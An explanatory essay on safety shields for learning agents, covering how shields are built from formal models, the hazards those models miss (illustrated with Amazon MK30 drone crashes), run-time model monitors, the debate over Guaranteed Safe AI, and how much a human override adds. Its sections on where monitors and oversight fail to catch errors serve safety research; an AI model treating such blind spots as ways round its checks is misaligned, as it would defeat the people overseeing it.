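# Hazards outside a safety shield's model, and whether human override catches them

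## Safety shields, their models and the human override

A safety shield is a program that blocks or replaces a learning machine's actions if they could lead to a forbidden state, such as a collision. It identifies these actions using a formal model, a mathematical description of the situations the machine can be in and what each action may lead to. The model is always simpler than the world, and the shield cannot block a danger that its designers left out of the model. This is one reason to keep a person as a final safeguard, with the power to stop, replace or countermand the machine's actions (a human override), since a person might notice a danger that is missing from the model. How often people do so, and whether they do so in time, is an empirical question.

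The machines in question are mostly reinforcement-learning agents, programs that repeatedly choose an action and receive an observation and a numerical reward from their environment. Over many rounds, an agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible. To find good actions, the agent has to try unfamiliar ones, some of which will be harmful. Designers can subtract reward for accidents, but Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that even a trained agent acting on its best knowledge is still not guaranteed to avoid unsafe actions.

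A shield supplies a safety guarantee from outside the learning program. Computer scientists first built shields for ordinary control software, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted them to learning agents. The method computes the shield in advance from a specification and an abstraction of the environment. The specification sets out safety rules in formal logic, such as that the water in a tank must not fall below one litre, or that a valve must not close within three seconds of opening. The abstraction is a simplified description that keeps some features of the environment and drops the rest. The method makes few assumptions about the learning program, which is much of its appeal because large neural networks are hard to verify.

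### A delivery drone on a grid

Könighofer and colleagues explain the construction with a drone that must deliver a package without hitting a building. Their map is a grid with columns numbered 1 to 6 and rows lettered A to F, and each cell is a state. The drone can head north, east, south or west, but a southwest wind may push it off course. If it heads north from cell 4A, it reaches 4B with probability p and drifts into 5B with probability 1 − p. Cells 5A and 5B contain a building, so they are forbidden. The designers can leave out anything that doesn't affect collisions, such as the temperature or the delivery address. They have good reason to leave out a lot, because the computation grows with the number of states. Current methods can handle billions of states, but real applications may need far more.

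The strictest kind of shield ignores the probabilities and treats the wind as an opponent that always makes the worst move for the drone. The algorithm works backwards from the forbidden cells. In each round it adds every state from which the wind can force the drone into a forbidden or previously added cell, whatever the drone does, and it stops when a round adds nothing new. Cell 4A is added in the first round because the worked example gives the drone two moves there, north and east, and in both cases a push to the northeast puts it in 5B. The added states are the dangerous ones, where the drone has not crashed but can no longer rule out a crash by its own choices. The remaining states form the safe region, which game theorists call the winning region. From any state in this region, the drone has at least one action that keeps it inside whatever the wind does, and in flight the shield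 permits only such actions.

Treating every gust as malicious can leave the drone with no permitted route at all, so a softer version works with numbers. The designers choose a risk limit ε and a horizon of h steps, for example the length of the mission or the life of the battery. They need the horizon because an event with a tiny chance at every step will happen eventually if the clock never stops. For each state s the algorithm computes x(s, h), the smallest probability of reaching a forbidden state within h steps that the drone can achieve by flying as carefully as possible. In forbidden states x equals 1, in all other states x(s, 0) equals 0, and the remaining values follow step by step:

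x(s, h) = min over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · x(s′, h − 1)

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The shield permits an action if the sum for that action is at most ε. If the wind displaces the drone 5% of the time, heading north from 4A carries a risk of 0.05 + 0.95 · x(4B, h − 1). A shield with ε = 0.03 blocks the move, and one with ε = 0.05 permits it only if the drone can leave 4B with no further risk.

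Könighofer and colleagues trained agents in simulation on another grid, with the same 5% wind and a horizon of 20 steps. The agent without a shield learned the shortest and narrowest path, close to the buildings. With ε at 0.03 or 0.05, the shielded agent still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from them. It also learned faster and received more reward than the unshielded agent. With ε at zero, the shielded agent took the longer route around the buildings and received less reward.

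The limit applies to each action separately, so the total risk can exceed it. Suppose an agent faces four steps in a row, each offering a harmless action and one with a 10% chance of disaster, and the limit is 10%. The shield permits the risky action at every step because the agent could choose only harmless actions afterwards. An agent that takes the risky action all four times meets disaster with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no general construction can both keep the total risk under a limit and allow every safe policy. The paper's own shields keep the total risk down by taking account of the agent's earlier choices, but they block some safe policies.

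### Masks, replacements and related filters

A shield can be connected to an agent in two ways. A pre-shield masks unsafe actions, giving the agent a list of safe ones before each choice. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. Masking is simple if the learning algorithm accepts a list of forbidden actions, as several common ones do. Replacing actions is generally easy to add, but it can disrupt learning because, unless the designers credit the reward to the replacement, the agent may associate an outcome with an action it never carried out. Both methods need a fallback in case the drone still ends up outside the safe region. Könighofer and colleagues suggest braking, landing or taking the least risky action available, though the model still determines which action counts as least risky.

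Software now automates most of this. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a toolkit in which one command generates the model from a simulated grid world with lava tiles, another component computes the risk of every action in every state, and a wrapper turns the result into a yes-or-no mask at each training step. The user does not have to write the model or even look at it. This works because the grid world is a program, from which software can derive a model. For a street or a back garden, somebody has to decide what the model includes.

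Shields belong to a wider family of safety filters, which check a controller's commands at run time. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, describe such a filter as a monitor that tests the proposed command, a fallback policy that can keep the system safe, and a scheme for intervening. Some filters use a control barrier function, a formula whose value is zero or higher in safe states. At each moment, the filter picks the command closest to the intended one that keeps that value from going negative. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026) uses a form of reachability analysis that computes the states from which even the best control cannot avoid failure within a given time under worst-case disturbances. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, also cover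 designs that switch from an unverified controller to a trusted backup near the edge of the safe set. Like shields, all of these depend on a model, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantees no longer hold when the real system differs significantly from it.

### Dangers that the model leaves out

An out-of-model hazard is a danger that the shield's model omits or represents wrongly. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge that a shield can keep a drone out of every state marked as a collision but cannot make a vision system classify an object correctly, and that it gives no protection against entering a bad state the model marks as harmless. Four kinds of hazard matter here, and Amazon's MK30 delivery drones have encountered two of them. These cases are relevant whether or not the MK30 carries a formal shield, because in each one the drone acted on an incomplete or incorrect representation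 of the world.

The simplest case is unmodelled dynamics, where things move in ways the model rules out. Suppose that in the model, wind on the grid can push the drone by at most one cell, but the real wind pushes it by two. The drone can then go from a cell in the safe region into a building in a single step, and the shield will have permitted the action that put it at risk.

Objects or properties may also be absent from the model altogether. On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 delivery drones flew into a mobile crane in Tolleson, Arizona. According to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes records of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), Amazon's ground crew made its morning rooftop scan at about 06:58 and found no obstacles. The crane went up between 07:30 and 08:00. By the time of the accident it reached about 197 feet, in an area that the drones were due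 to cross at about 200 feet. The first drone struck at 09:49, and the crane operator stopped work to look into it. He or she was still doing so when the second drone, which had taken off about seven minutes after the first impact, hit the crane nine minutes after the first. The ground crew scanned for obstacles only twice a day, and the crane went up between scans. According to Fox Business' *Amazon delivery drones crash into crane, prompting NTSB, FAA investigation*, Amazon told reporters that it had found no fault in the drones or their supporting technology, and that it had added visual inspections of the landscape to watch for cranes.

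A sensor fault can cause an accident even when the shield's model is right. In December 2024, two Amazon MK30 drones on a test range in Pendleton, Oregon, cut power to their propellers in mid-air and fell, one from 217 feet and the other, four minutes later, from 183. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) carries Bloomberg's account that faulty readings from the lidar, which measures distance with laser light, led the software to register a landing and shut the propellers down. Stopping the propellers on the ground is a good rule. The NTSB's probable cause for one of the crashes, which RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces, was an improper altitude indication from a recent software update. Bloomberg also reported that the update had made the sensors easier for rain to confuse, but FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone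 Incident in Texas* notes that the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. Whatever caused the false reading, a shield that took its altitude from the same sensor would have classed the shutdown as safe.

Other hazards arise in open-world situations, which nobody could have listed beforehand because people make up rules as they go. For example, a firefighter in a garden might cross both arms overhead to wave off a descending drone because a rescue helicopter is on its way. A passer-by with ordinary common sense would probably understand this at once. The drone's model may well include people as obstacles to avoid, but it cannot represent a prohibition that began ten seconds ago and exists only as a gesture. Although engineers can add cranes to a map, they cannot add every rule that a stranger might improvise.

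### Where the person sits

What a person can do about hazards outside a shield's model depends on their job. A supervisor at the controls, such as a safety driver in a self-driving car or a pilot watching an autopilot, can take over at any moment. But the supervisor often has to notice the hazard without any prompt, perhaps after uneventful hours, and may then have only seconds to act.

A remote adviser answers questions that the vehicle sends, usually without steering it. This helps when the software detects that it is stuck. If the firefighter's gesture made the drone stop and send a query, an adviser could explain the gesture. An adviser is of little help in a silent failure, in which the automation misses the hazard and sends neither a warning nor a question.

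Advice also fails when the person receiving it cannot act. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016. The jet dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while an instructor flying nearby radioed orders to recover at 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. An automatic ground-collision system, a safety filter, then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The instructor had recognised the danger well before the filter acted but could intervene only by radio. Such filters are designed to wait until the system reaches the edge of the safe set. The ground, unlike the crane in Tolleson, was a hazard the filter's designers had planned for.

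An overseer can watch the agent while it learns. Alshiekh and colleagues describe earlier work in which a human teacher suggests safe actions when either the learner or the teacher thinks it necessary to prevent a catastrophe, and in some versions also adjusts the reward. They compare a shield to a teacher who steps in only when absolutely necessary. Once the overseer leaves, the agent has only what it learned from the interventions, which may not be enough. Könighofer and colleagues observe that exploring unsafe states can help an agent to generalise, and an agent whose overseer always stopped it in time has explored few of them.

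Noticing a hazard is not enough in any of these roles. In November 2026 an MK30 drone making a delivery to a back garden in Huntington Woods, Michigan, rose into a fibre-optic cable, lost a propeller and came down on the neighbour's garage. Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage* quotes the customer, Jim Brennan, who realised that the drone was beneath the cable and was going to hit it, but had no control over the aircraft. Detection means noticing a hazard early enough, and acting well enough, to prevent the harm, so by that standard nobody detected the cable.

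Graceful degradation is the lesser achievement of limiting the harm after a hazard has slipped through or a function has failed. A year earlier, in Waco, Texas, another MK30 clipped an internet cable as it left a customer's yard. The Independent's *Amazon under federal investigation after delivery drone cuts internet cable* reports that its motors shut down and it made a controlled descent, with no injuries. Amazon credits the aircraft's design for that outcome. A person can also limit damage, for example by grounding a fleet after the first collision, but nobody did so in Tolleson in the seven minutes before the second drone took off. The question for any person behind a shield is therefore whether they detect a hazard from outside the model, limit the damage, or do neither.

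## What a shield's proof covers

A shield guarantees that the machine never reaches a forbidden state, provided that the machine starts in the safe region, its sensors report the state correctly, and the model includes every possible outcome of each action. The proof goes one step at a time. In a safe state, the shield permits only actions whose modelled outcomes are all safe. If the real outcome is one of these, the machine is still in the safe region, and the same reasoning covers the next step. The proof does not show that the model is complete or that the sensors work. If the real system does not fit the model, the guarantee no longer applies (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016, *ModelPlex*).

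The guarantee still holds if the model overestimates a hazard. If the model lets the wind push the drone by two cells and the real wind never pushes it more than one, the drone only takes some needless detours. The guarantee breaks if the real wind can push the drone farther than the model allows. A designer who is unsure about the wind can therefore assume more of it and accept a less useful drone, but this only works for hazards the designer thought of.

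### Two situations, one state

The limit has a short proof. An abstraction assigns every real situation to a model state, and many situations share a state. Suppose the drone has open air ahead in one situation and a clean pane of glass ahead in another. If the model has no feature that distinguishes glass from air, both situations belong to the same state, which we can call "clear ahead".

The shield permits or blocks an action based only on the action and the model state. Here the model state is the same whether the drone faces glass or open air, so the shield must treat flying forward the same way in both situations. It must either permit the move and risk a collision with the glass, or block it and keep the drone from crossing open air. More computing time does not help, because the model state lacks the information that distinguishes the two situations. A shield with memory can distinguish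 them only if their histories of model states differ, for example because the drone earlier detected a window frame.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, describe the same problem in world models learned from data. If the learned state omits or merges a feature such as the room left for an escape, a risk score computed from that state cannot reliably reconstruct it. Better-calibrated probabilities don't help either, because the hazard is not among the possibilities to which the model assigns probabilities. In their example, two traffic scenes look alike and develop alike for the next few moments, but in one of them a guardrail and a neighbouring car leave no room to swerve.

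Merging does no harm if the same actions are safe in all the merged situations. Where they are not, designers can at least choose which way the model errs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "sound abstraction" for a model that always errs towards caution. A model is sound if, for each of its states, it allows for every outcome that could follow from any real situation the state represents. A sound model of "clear ahead" would therefore have to include a collision with glass, and a worst-case shield would then forbid the drone to fly forward anywhere that looked clear. The guarantee would hold, but the drone could make very few deliveries.

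### A wrong number

A model can also include a hazard and get its probability wrong. In an invented example, a drone has to fly ten steps beside a wall, with no other route, and the shield allows a total risk of 5%. The model gives the wind a 0.5% chance of pushing the drone into the wall at each step. The calculated risk over the whole flight is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or 4.9%, so the shield approves it. But a gap between two buildings upwind funnels the air, and the true chance is 2% per step, which makes the real risk 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18.3%. The shield's arithmetic is correct, but it has approved a flight with almost four times the risk its limit allows.

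Dalrymple and colleagues give a rule for including model error in the guarantee. If designers have proved a policy safe for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most δ at each step, the policy stays safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. With δ at 1%, that is 90% over ten steps and 37% over a hundred. The rule is correct, but designers need to know δ to use it. The designers of the drone's shield would have had to know how wrong their wind figure might be, and knowing that would probably have led them to use a different figure.

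### Checking the model while the machine runs

Formal methods can help with a bad model by continually comparing it with what happens. The best-developed technique, Mitsch and Platzer's ModelPlex, takes a model that engineers have already proved safe and derives run-time checks from it, along with a proof that the checks are correct.

Their running example is a water tank with a maximum level m. A controller reads the level x at least every T seconds and sets a flow f, positive for filling and negative for draining, of at most one litre per second either way. In the model, the controller may choose any f up to (m − x)/T, because even the largest permitted inflow cannot then overfill the tank before the next reading. ModelPlex turns the model into arithmetic on two successive readings. In slightly simplified form, the check is:

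−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x_before)/T, and x_after = x_before + f · t, and 0 ≤ t ≤ T

Here t is the time between the two readings, and neither level may be negative. If the numbers satisfy the formula, what happened is consistent with the model and the proof applies to that step. Otherwise the proof does not apply, and a fallback takes over. In practice, engineers allow some slack around the expected level because the model ignores effects such as that of water pressure on flow.

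This comparison of successive readings is a model monitor. ModelPlex also produces a controller monitor, which works much like a post-shield for the commands that the verified model forbids.

A made-up example shows why a model monitor is not enough by itself. Suppose the tank has a capacity of 100 litres, the controller acts every 4 seconds, and a worn valve admits 50% more water than the controller commands. When the tank contains 60 litres, the controller chooses the maximum inflow of 1 litre per second, so the next reading should be 64 litres. It is 66, and the monitor raises the alarm with 34 litres to spare. But suppose the valve fails only when the tank already contains 98 litres. The controller chooses 0.5 litres per second, which should bring the level to exactly 100 litres, but the valve admits 3 litres instead of 2. The tank has already overflowed by the next reading, which is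 the monitor's first chance to detect the fault.

Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a prediction monitor, which checks before each step whether the worst deviation that the engineers consider possible could make the next state unsafe. If the engineers had allowed for valves that admit 50% too much, the monitor would have rejected the 0.5 litres per second at 98 litres. This restores a safety guarantee as long as the real deviation stays within the assumed bound. Mitsch and Platzer state that no guarantee is possible if the real system may be arbitrarily far from the model. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose full state the sensors cannot observe. The guarantee there is similarly conditional, in that a violation is recoverable "in the model" if the fallback takes over as soon as the violation starts. But engineers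 proved the fallback safe using the same model that has just turned out to be wrong.

### Learning with a doubtful model

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) describes an approach called justified speculative control. As long as the last observation fits the model, the agent chooses among the actions that the controller monitor approves. When the observation does not fit, the agent may choose any action, because the failed model no longer justifies the list of safe actions derived from it, and the action that would save the machine may well not be on that list. The paper's safety theorem therefore covers only environments that the model describes accurately.

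Fulton and Platzer tested justified speculative control in a simulation of adaptive cruise control, in which a car brakes, accelerates or holds its speed relative to the car ahead. After 1,000 training steps, they ran the learned policy from each of 12,848 starting states. With an accurate model, ordinary learning led to crashes from 10,644 of these states and justified speculative control from none, though from 12,559 of them the car using justified speculative control braked so much that it lost the car ahead. They then added a fault missing from the model, a 5% chance of a sudden two-unit shift in the distance between the cars. Justified speculative control now crashed from 3 starting states and ordinary learning from 10,950. When the chance of a shift was 50%, a variant that rewarded the agent for returning to states that fit the model did slightly better, with 34 crashes against 41.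 These results are encouraging for only one type of error, because the fault changed the distance between the cars, which is the quantity the monitor checks.

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) replaces the single model with a set of candidates. If a robot must avoid an obstacle, for instance, one candidate may treat the obstacle as stationary, another as moving in a straight line and another as weaving. The agent takes only actions that are safe under every remaining candidate, and it discards a candidate as soon as an observation contradicts it. It can also favour safe actions whose results would distinguish the candidates, because discarding one may give it more actions to choose from.

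The safety proof assumes that one candidate model is accurate. Observations never contradict an accurate model, so it stays in the set. The agent takes only actions that are safe under every remaining candidate, so its actions are safe under the accurate one and therefore in reality. In a cruise-control simulation where an unknown factor multiplied the car's acceleration, the method had no crashes over 1,000 training episodes, while justified speculative control had 204.

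All of this assumes that the set contains an accurate model. If it doesn't, a wrong candidate may fit every observation until the crash. The observations may also eliminate every candidate, in which case Fulton and Platzer's basic algorithm, as published, permits every action because no model is left to rule any out. The method lets a shield tolerate a wider range of errors, much wider in some domains, but someone still has to write down the possibilities, or at least the kinds of possibility, before the machine starts.

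### Errors that leave no trace

A monitor helps only if the error changes something the sensors measure while there is still time to act. It can catch weak brakes if the driver or the software brakes gently before having to brake hard. It can also catch a strong wind, because the wind pushes the drone around over an open field well before the drone gets near a building.

As the drone approaches the glass wall, every prediction about its position, speed and battery charge is correct, so no observation contradicts the model until the drone hits the wall. The crane in Tolleson was the same kind of hazard for any model that treated the space it occupied as empty air.

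A sensor fault may or may not contradict the shield's model. An altimeter reading that jumps by 200 feet in one time step contradicts any reasonable model of flight. A reading that drifts upward an inch at a time may never do so, because the controller keeps lowering the drone to hold the reading steady, and the readings continue to match the model as the drone sinks.

A monitor that tests predictions about motion does not test whether the list of forbidden states is correct. Suppose a firefighter waves off a drone, but it lands anyway in the path of the rescue helicopter, because the list does not forbid landing there. The monitor would not detect the error, since every reading matches the model before, during and after the landing.

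The model for the drone by the wall has the wrong probability for the wind. ModelPlex tests whether the model allows an observed step. A similar monitor on this drone would never raise an alarm, even as the drone hit the wall, because the model allows the wind to blow it there. Finding the error requires counting how often the wind pushes the drone and comparing that frequency with the model's probability.

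Counting drifts is a slow way to estimate their chance when they are rare. If the true chance is 2% per step, the first drift into the wall comes after 50 steps on average, or about five flights, and in this example it causes a crash. One crash is still weak evidence against the model's 0.5%, because even if that figure were right, there would be a 22% chance of at least one drift in 50 steps. Each drift multiplies the odds in favour of 2% over 0.5% by four, while each calm step lowers them by about 1.5%. Starting from even odds, it takes roughly 230 steps on average to reach 20 to 1, including four or five crashes. The operator can learn faster and with fewer crashes if small gusts in open air show how often large ones occur beside the wall. This requires the further assumption that the wind behaves similarly in both places, which is false in the example.

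### Putting the faults into the model

Designers can also model faults. Könighofer and colleagues recommend this for sensors and for actuators, the parts that carry out commands. They suggest giving each failure a probability and keeping the total risk low, because leaving failures out of the model is too optimistic and assuming that these parts always fail is too pessimistic to produce a useful shield.

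This is good advice, and it brings some out-of-model hazards into the model, but it also makes the shield more cautious. If the drone's designers put the true figure of 2% into the model, the shield approves two steps beside the wall, at a risk of 4.0%, but rejects three, at 5.9%, and so rules out the ten-step flight. Fulton and Platzer's 2019 paper includes a geometrical case. One of their automatic model updates takes an obstacle that the original model treated as a fixed point and lets it move in a circle. The updated controller must then keep clear of the whole circle, wherever the obstacle is on it.

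*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a literature review by the founder of the company STATE16, gives the general rule that a cautious filter keeps a set of all the states the machine might be in, given its sensor errors and delays, and approves an action only if it is safe in every one. As the set grows, the filter approves fewer actions. In Or's example, a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 metres per second needs 0.95 metres to stop, including a safety margin. If a blocked view reduces the distance it can rely on to 0.8 metres, the filter should stop or change the movement, even if the aisle is probably empty.

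The reply works best for faults whose frequency can be measured. A manufacturer can test a thousand altimeters and count the failures. No comparable number exists for clean glass in the path of a delivery drone, or for improvised hand signals, and guessing one brings back the problem of the wrong wind figure. Redundant sensors have a related weakness. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two components each fail at most once in n uses, and fail independently, both fail together at most once in n² uses. Two sensors that each fail once in a thousand uses would then fail together once in a million. But fog that blinds one camera usually blinds the camera next to it, so the rate of joint failure may be much closer to one in a thousand.

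### The dispute over world models

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this kind of guarantee from drones and water tanks to advanced AI systems. In a position paper whose 17 authors include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, they propose that such systems come with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, which is a program that produces a proof or a bound on the risk. They argue that testing alone can't support high confidence, because testers miss things and conditions change. For example, if human drivers become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to the cars, safe miles recorded before that change become much weaker evidence of safety.

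"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks approaches to world modeling by how much safety each would give if it worked. Level 0 has no explicit model, and level 1 uses a neural network that simulates the world in a way nobody can inspect. Level 2 uses machine learning to generate causal models, which people can test against scientific ones. At level 3, the causal models have been fully audited by human experts. At level 4, the model has been formally verified as a sound abstraction of the laws of physics. Level 5 uses no model and instead requires safety in every possible world. The paper acknowledges that even level 4 leaves gaps. For example, physics alone is not enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells.

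The model does not have to describe everything. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann (2025) explains that it needs to be accurate but not exact. For example, the statement that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true and useful without specifying the temperature any further. Ammann, one of the paper's authors, also gives the example of guaranteeing that a virus cannot infect people. One could check whether any of the virus's proteins can get it through the membrane of a human cell, without simulating a whole body. Ammann accepts that this test would also rule out some helpful gene therapies.

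Critics doubt that anyone can build such models for the situations that matter. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that engineers have understood the practical limits of formal verification for decades, and that people should be extremely sceptical of promises of strong near-term guarantees against major AI threats. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that using a world model replaces the original problem with that of showing that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong.

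Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. First, a model can include uncertainty about itself. Second, if an AI system could reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, that would show that accurate models are possible. Third, every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

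The last answer seems to me the strongest in form, but it works less well for omissions than for errors. An auditor can read "wind: 0.5%" and ask where the number came from, but has to think of glass unaided because the model doesn't mention it. The argument from capable AI systems also has a gap, since such a system's knowledge of the world may exist only in a form that people cannot check. The paper suggests there may be a trade-off here for human behaviour, where a highly accurate model may not be interpretable. It proposes letting the model specify a set of things people might do and having the verifier check them all. That could work well for where a firefighter might run, but it is harder to see how it would work for what a firefighter's raised arms might mean.

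A shield's guarantee is conditional, and run-time monitoring is useful because it checks part of the condition. One commenter on Ammann's essay calls monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if one really had a guarantee. That is a fair criticism of the word "guaranteed", but not of the method.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about scope. Ammann recommends the approach for domains that science understands well, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and considers it less suitable where the outcome depends on what individual people do. Steve Omohundro, Ammann's co-author on the paper, notes in a comment on the essay that a good design can reduce what the model has to cover. A DNA synthesis machine doesn't need a model that predicts which sequences are harmful if it makes only those on a list that a safety board has approved. A list of approved gardens would work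 less well for a delivery drone, because it could become wrong when somebody puts up a crane.

The British government's research funding agency ARIA has backed the idea with a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple led. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), Dalrymple said the programme had changed course because frontier AI was progressing faster than expected, and called for broader mathematical tools in place of specialised AI systems. The programme originally aimed to demonstrate quantitative guarantees in physical applications, but according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, its applied work is now shifting towards cybersecurity. Software is easier to prove things about, because a program's code already describes precisely much of what the program can do. One of the guiding questions in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2* is still how to expand the types of systems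 that researchers can model formally.

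## When a human override adds protection

A person can catch a hazard that the shield missed only if the hazard is visible to them and they notice it, understand that it calls for action, have enough time left, and then do the right thing. The customer in Michigan understood the danger but had no controls. In Tolleson, the crane went up between scans, so the hazard was not visible when it needed to be.

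### A chain of probabilities

The numbers in this example are invented, though experiments with drivers have measured some of the real ones. Take 100 hazards that a shield has missed. The person can see 80 of them, and notices and correctly interprets 70% of those, which leaves 56. In half of these cases there is still time to act, which leaves 28, and the person handles 90% of them correctly:

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.252

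The person therefore prevents about 25 of the 100 accidents, even though each step succeeds at least 50% of the time. Flying more slowly, so that there is time to act in 75% of cases instead of 50%, would prevent nearly 13 more accidents, whereas perfect handling would prevent fewer than three more.

Each percentage applies only to the hazards that got through the earlier steps, so it is risky to multiply the share of hazards noticed in one study by the share that left enough time to react in another. Suppose half the hazards are obvious and half are subtle. People notice 90% of the obvious ones and have time to deal with 90% of those they notice, while for the subtle ones both figures are 10%. Both figures average 50% across all hazards, and multiplying those averages gives 25%. The true share of hazards that people notice and have time to deal with is 41%, the average of 81% and 1%, because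 the hazards that people notice are mostly the ones that leave them time.

### Limiting the loss

The other 75 hazards do cause harm, but the person may be able to reduce it. Assume that every hazard would cost the same if nobody did anything, and that the person halves the loss in 40 of the 75 cases. That saves as much as preventing another 20 accidents, so the person's total contribution is worth 45. In general:

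share of the loss saved = D + (1 − D) · g · r

D is the share of hazards the person detects in time, g is the share of the remaining cases in which they limit the harm, and r is the fraction of the loss saved in those cases. Here the sum is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.53 × 0.5, or 0.45.

D measures detection and the rest of the formula measures graceful degradation, and a person can be good at one and poor at the other. An attendant at a water tank might foresee only 5 overflows in 100 but close a valve in 90 of the other 95, saving 80% of the loss each time. This is equivalent to preventing 5 + 72 = 77 accidents. A safety driver who prevents 60 crashes in 100, and saves a tenth of the loss in 10 of the other 40, achieves the equivalent of 61. The driver detects twelve times as many hazards but saves less overall. Nearly all of a driver's value has to come from detection because a crash is over in a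 moment, while a flood does its damage over hours.

A human override should get credit only for what the machine would not have done alone. For example, an operator who had ordered the Waco drone's controlled descent would have added no protection, because the drone would have made that descent without the order.

### The cost of false overrides

People also intervene when the machine is right. A false override replaces a safe action with a worse one, and the harm it does must be subtracted from the harm the person prevents. Suppose the 100 missed hazards arise over a million flights, and the person wrongly intervenes in one flight in 10,000, or 100 times in total. If most of these false overrides only delay a parcel but one in ten does as much damage as an average missed hazard, together they do as much damage as 10 accidents, and the person's net contribution falls from 45 to 35.

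If the person wrongly intervenes in one flight in 2,000, there are 500 false overrides, which together do as much harm as 50 accidents. The override now does slightly more harm than good. Missed hazards are so rare in this example that even a very low rate of mistakes on ordinary flights can outweigh the rescues. A remote adviser's wrong answer can also count as a false override, as when one adviser gave a self-driving car a mistaken answer about a school bus.

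Designers can limit this drawback by giving the person power only to stop or slow the machine. That works well for a warehouse robot but less well for an aircraft, which cannot stop in mid-air. They can also let the shield check the person's commands as well as the agent's. The shield then blocks any false override that its model identifies as dangerous, but it may also block an override that would prevent an accident. Giving the shield more authority over the person leaves the person less able to correct for errors in its model. For example, if the map marks a flat roof as forbidden, the shield will stop an operator from landing the drone there to get out of the way of a rescue helicopter.

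### When the person shares the machine's blind spot

A common-cause failure is one fault that defeats two safeguards at once. The clearest case is a camera fault when a remote operator sees only through the machine's own cameras. If dirt on the lens hides a cable from the shield, it hides the cable from the operator too.

Tests on ordinary hazards will not reveal this problem. Suppose an operator's video shows 95% of all hazards clearly, and the other figures from the first example are unchanged. One would expect the operator to prevent about 30 of 100 accidents. But the operator is needed for the hazards that the shield missed, and the shield may have missed many of them because the picture was bad. If only 30% of those hazards are visible on the video, the operator prevents 9 accidents.

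*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about software that evaluates other software. The value of the evaluator's results as evidence depends on how independent it is of the system it evaluates, and shared data or internal representations can make both fail together. The paper describes a hypothetical robot that loses track of an obstacle hidden from view, predicts a clear path, and then has too little time to stop. A person watching through the robot's camera would not see the obstacle either, although a person standing in the aisle might.

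If the operator's screen draws only the objects in the shield's model, it has the same gaps as the shield, however good the sensors are. If the model leaves out a pane of glass, the screen does too.

Something similar happened in 1979, when a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983), by the Danish engineer Rasmussen, quotes the operators' testimony to Congress. One operator, Frederick, said that the designers had built the indicators for the accidents they anticipated, and that in other accidents "the indications are insufficient and they may lead you to make wrong inferences". Frederick had followed the emergency procedure in reading a high level on one gauge as a sign of too much water, but the reactor was losing coolant. The operators were on site and looking at working instruments, but both the instruments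 and the procedure were based on the designers' idea of what could go wrong.

An operator aboard the vehicle may not have a view independent of its sensors either. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, gives the example of Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice in its airspeed sensors gave the pilots false readings. A safety driver looking through a windscreen can still see the road when dirt covers the car's cameras, but fog affects both the driver and the cameras.

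### Two hopes from 1951

The argument over what people contribute to automated systems goes back to the planning of American air traffic control. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951) considered which tasks should go to people and which to machines. Paul Fitts edited the report, which ten psychologists wrote, and its comparison of people and machines became known as the Fitts list.

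According to the list, people were better than the machines of the day at six things: detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a lot of information for years and recalling the relevant part, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and using judgement. Machines were better at fast, smooth and powerful responses, repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, deduction and calculation, and doing many things at once. The psychologists added that they could not foresee what machines might do later.

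The human column fairly describes someone who might catch a hazard outside the shield's model. According to the report, the eye can see a black wire a sixteenth of an inch thick from a quarter of a mile away against a clear sky, an example that suits delivery drones. The report adds that an experienced controller can handle a new kind of emergency by drawing on similar past cases.

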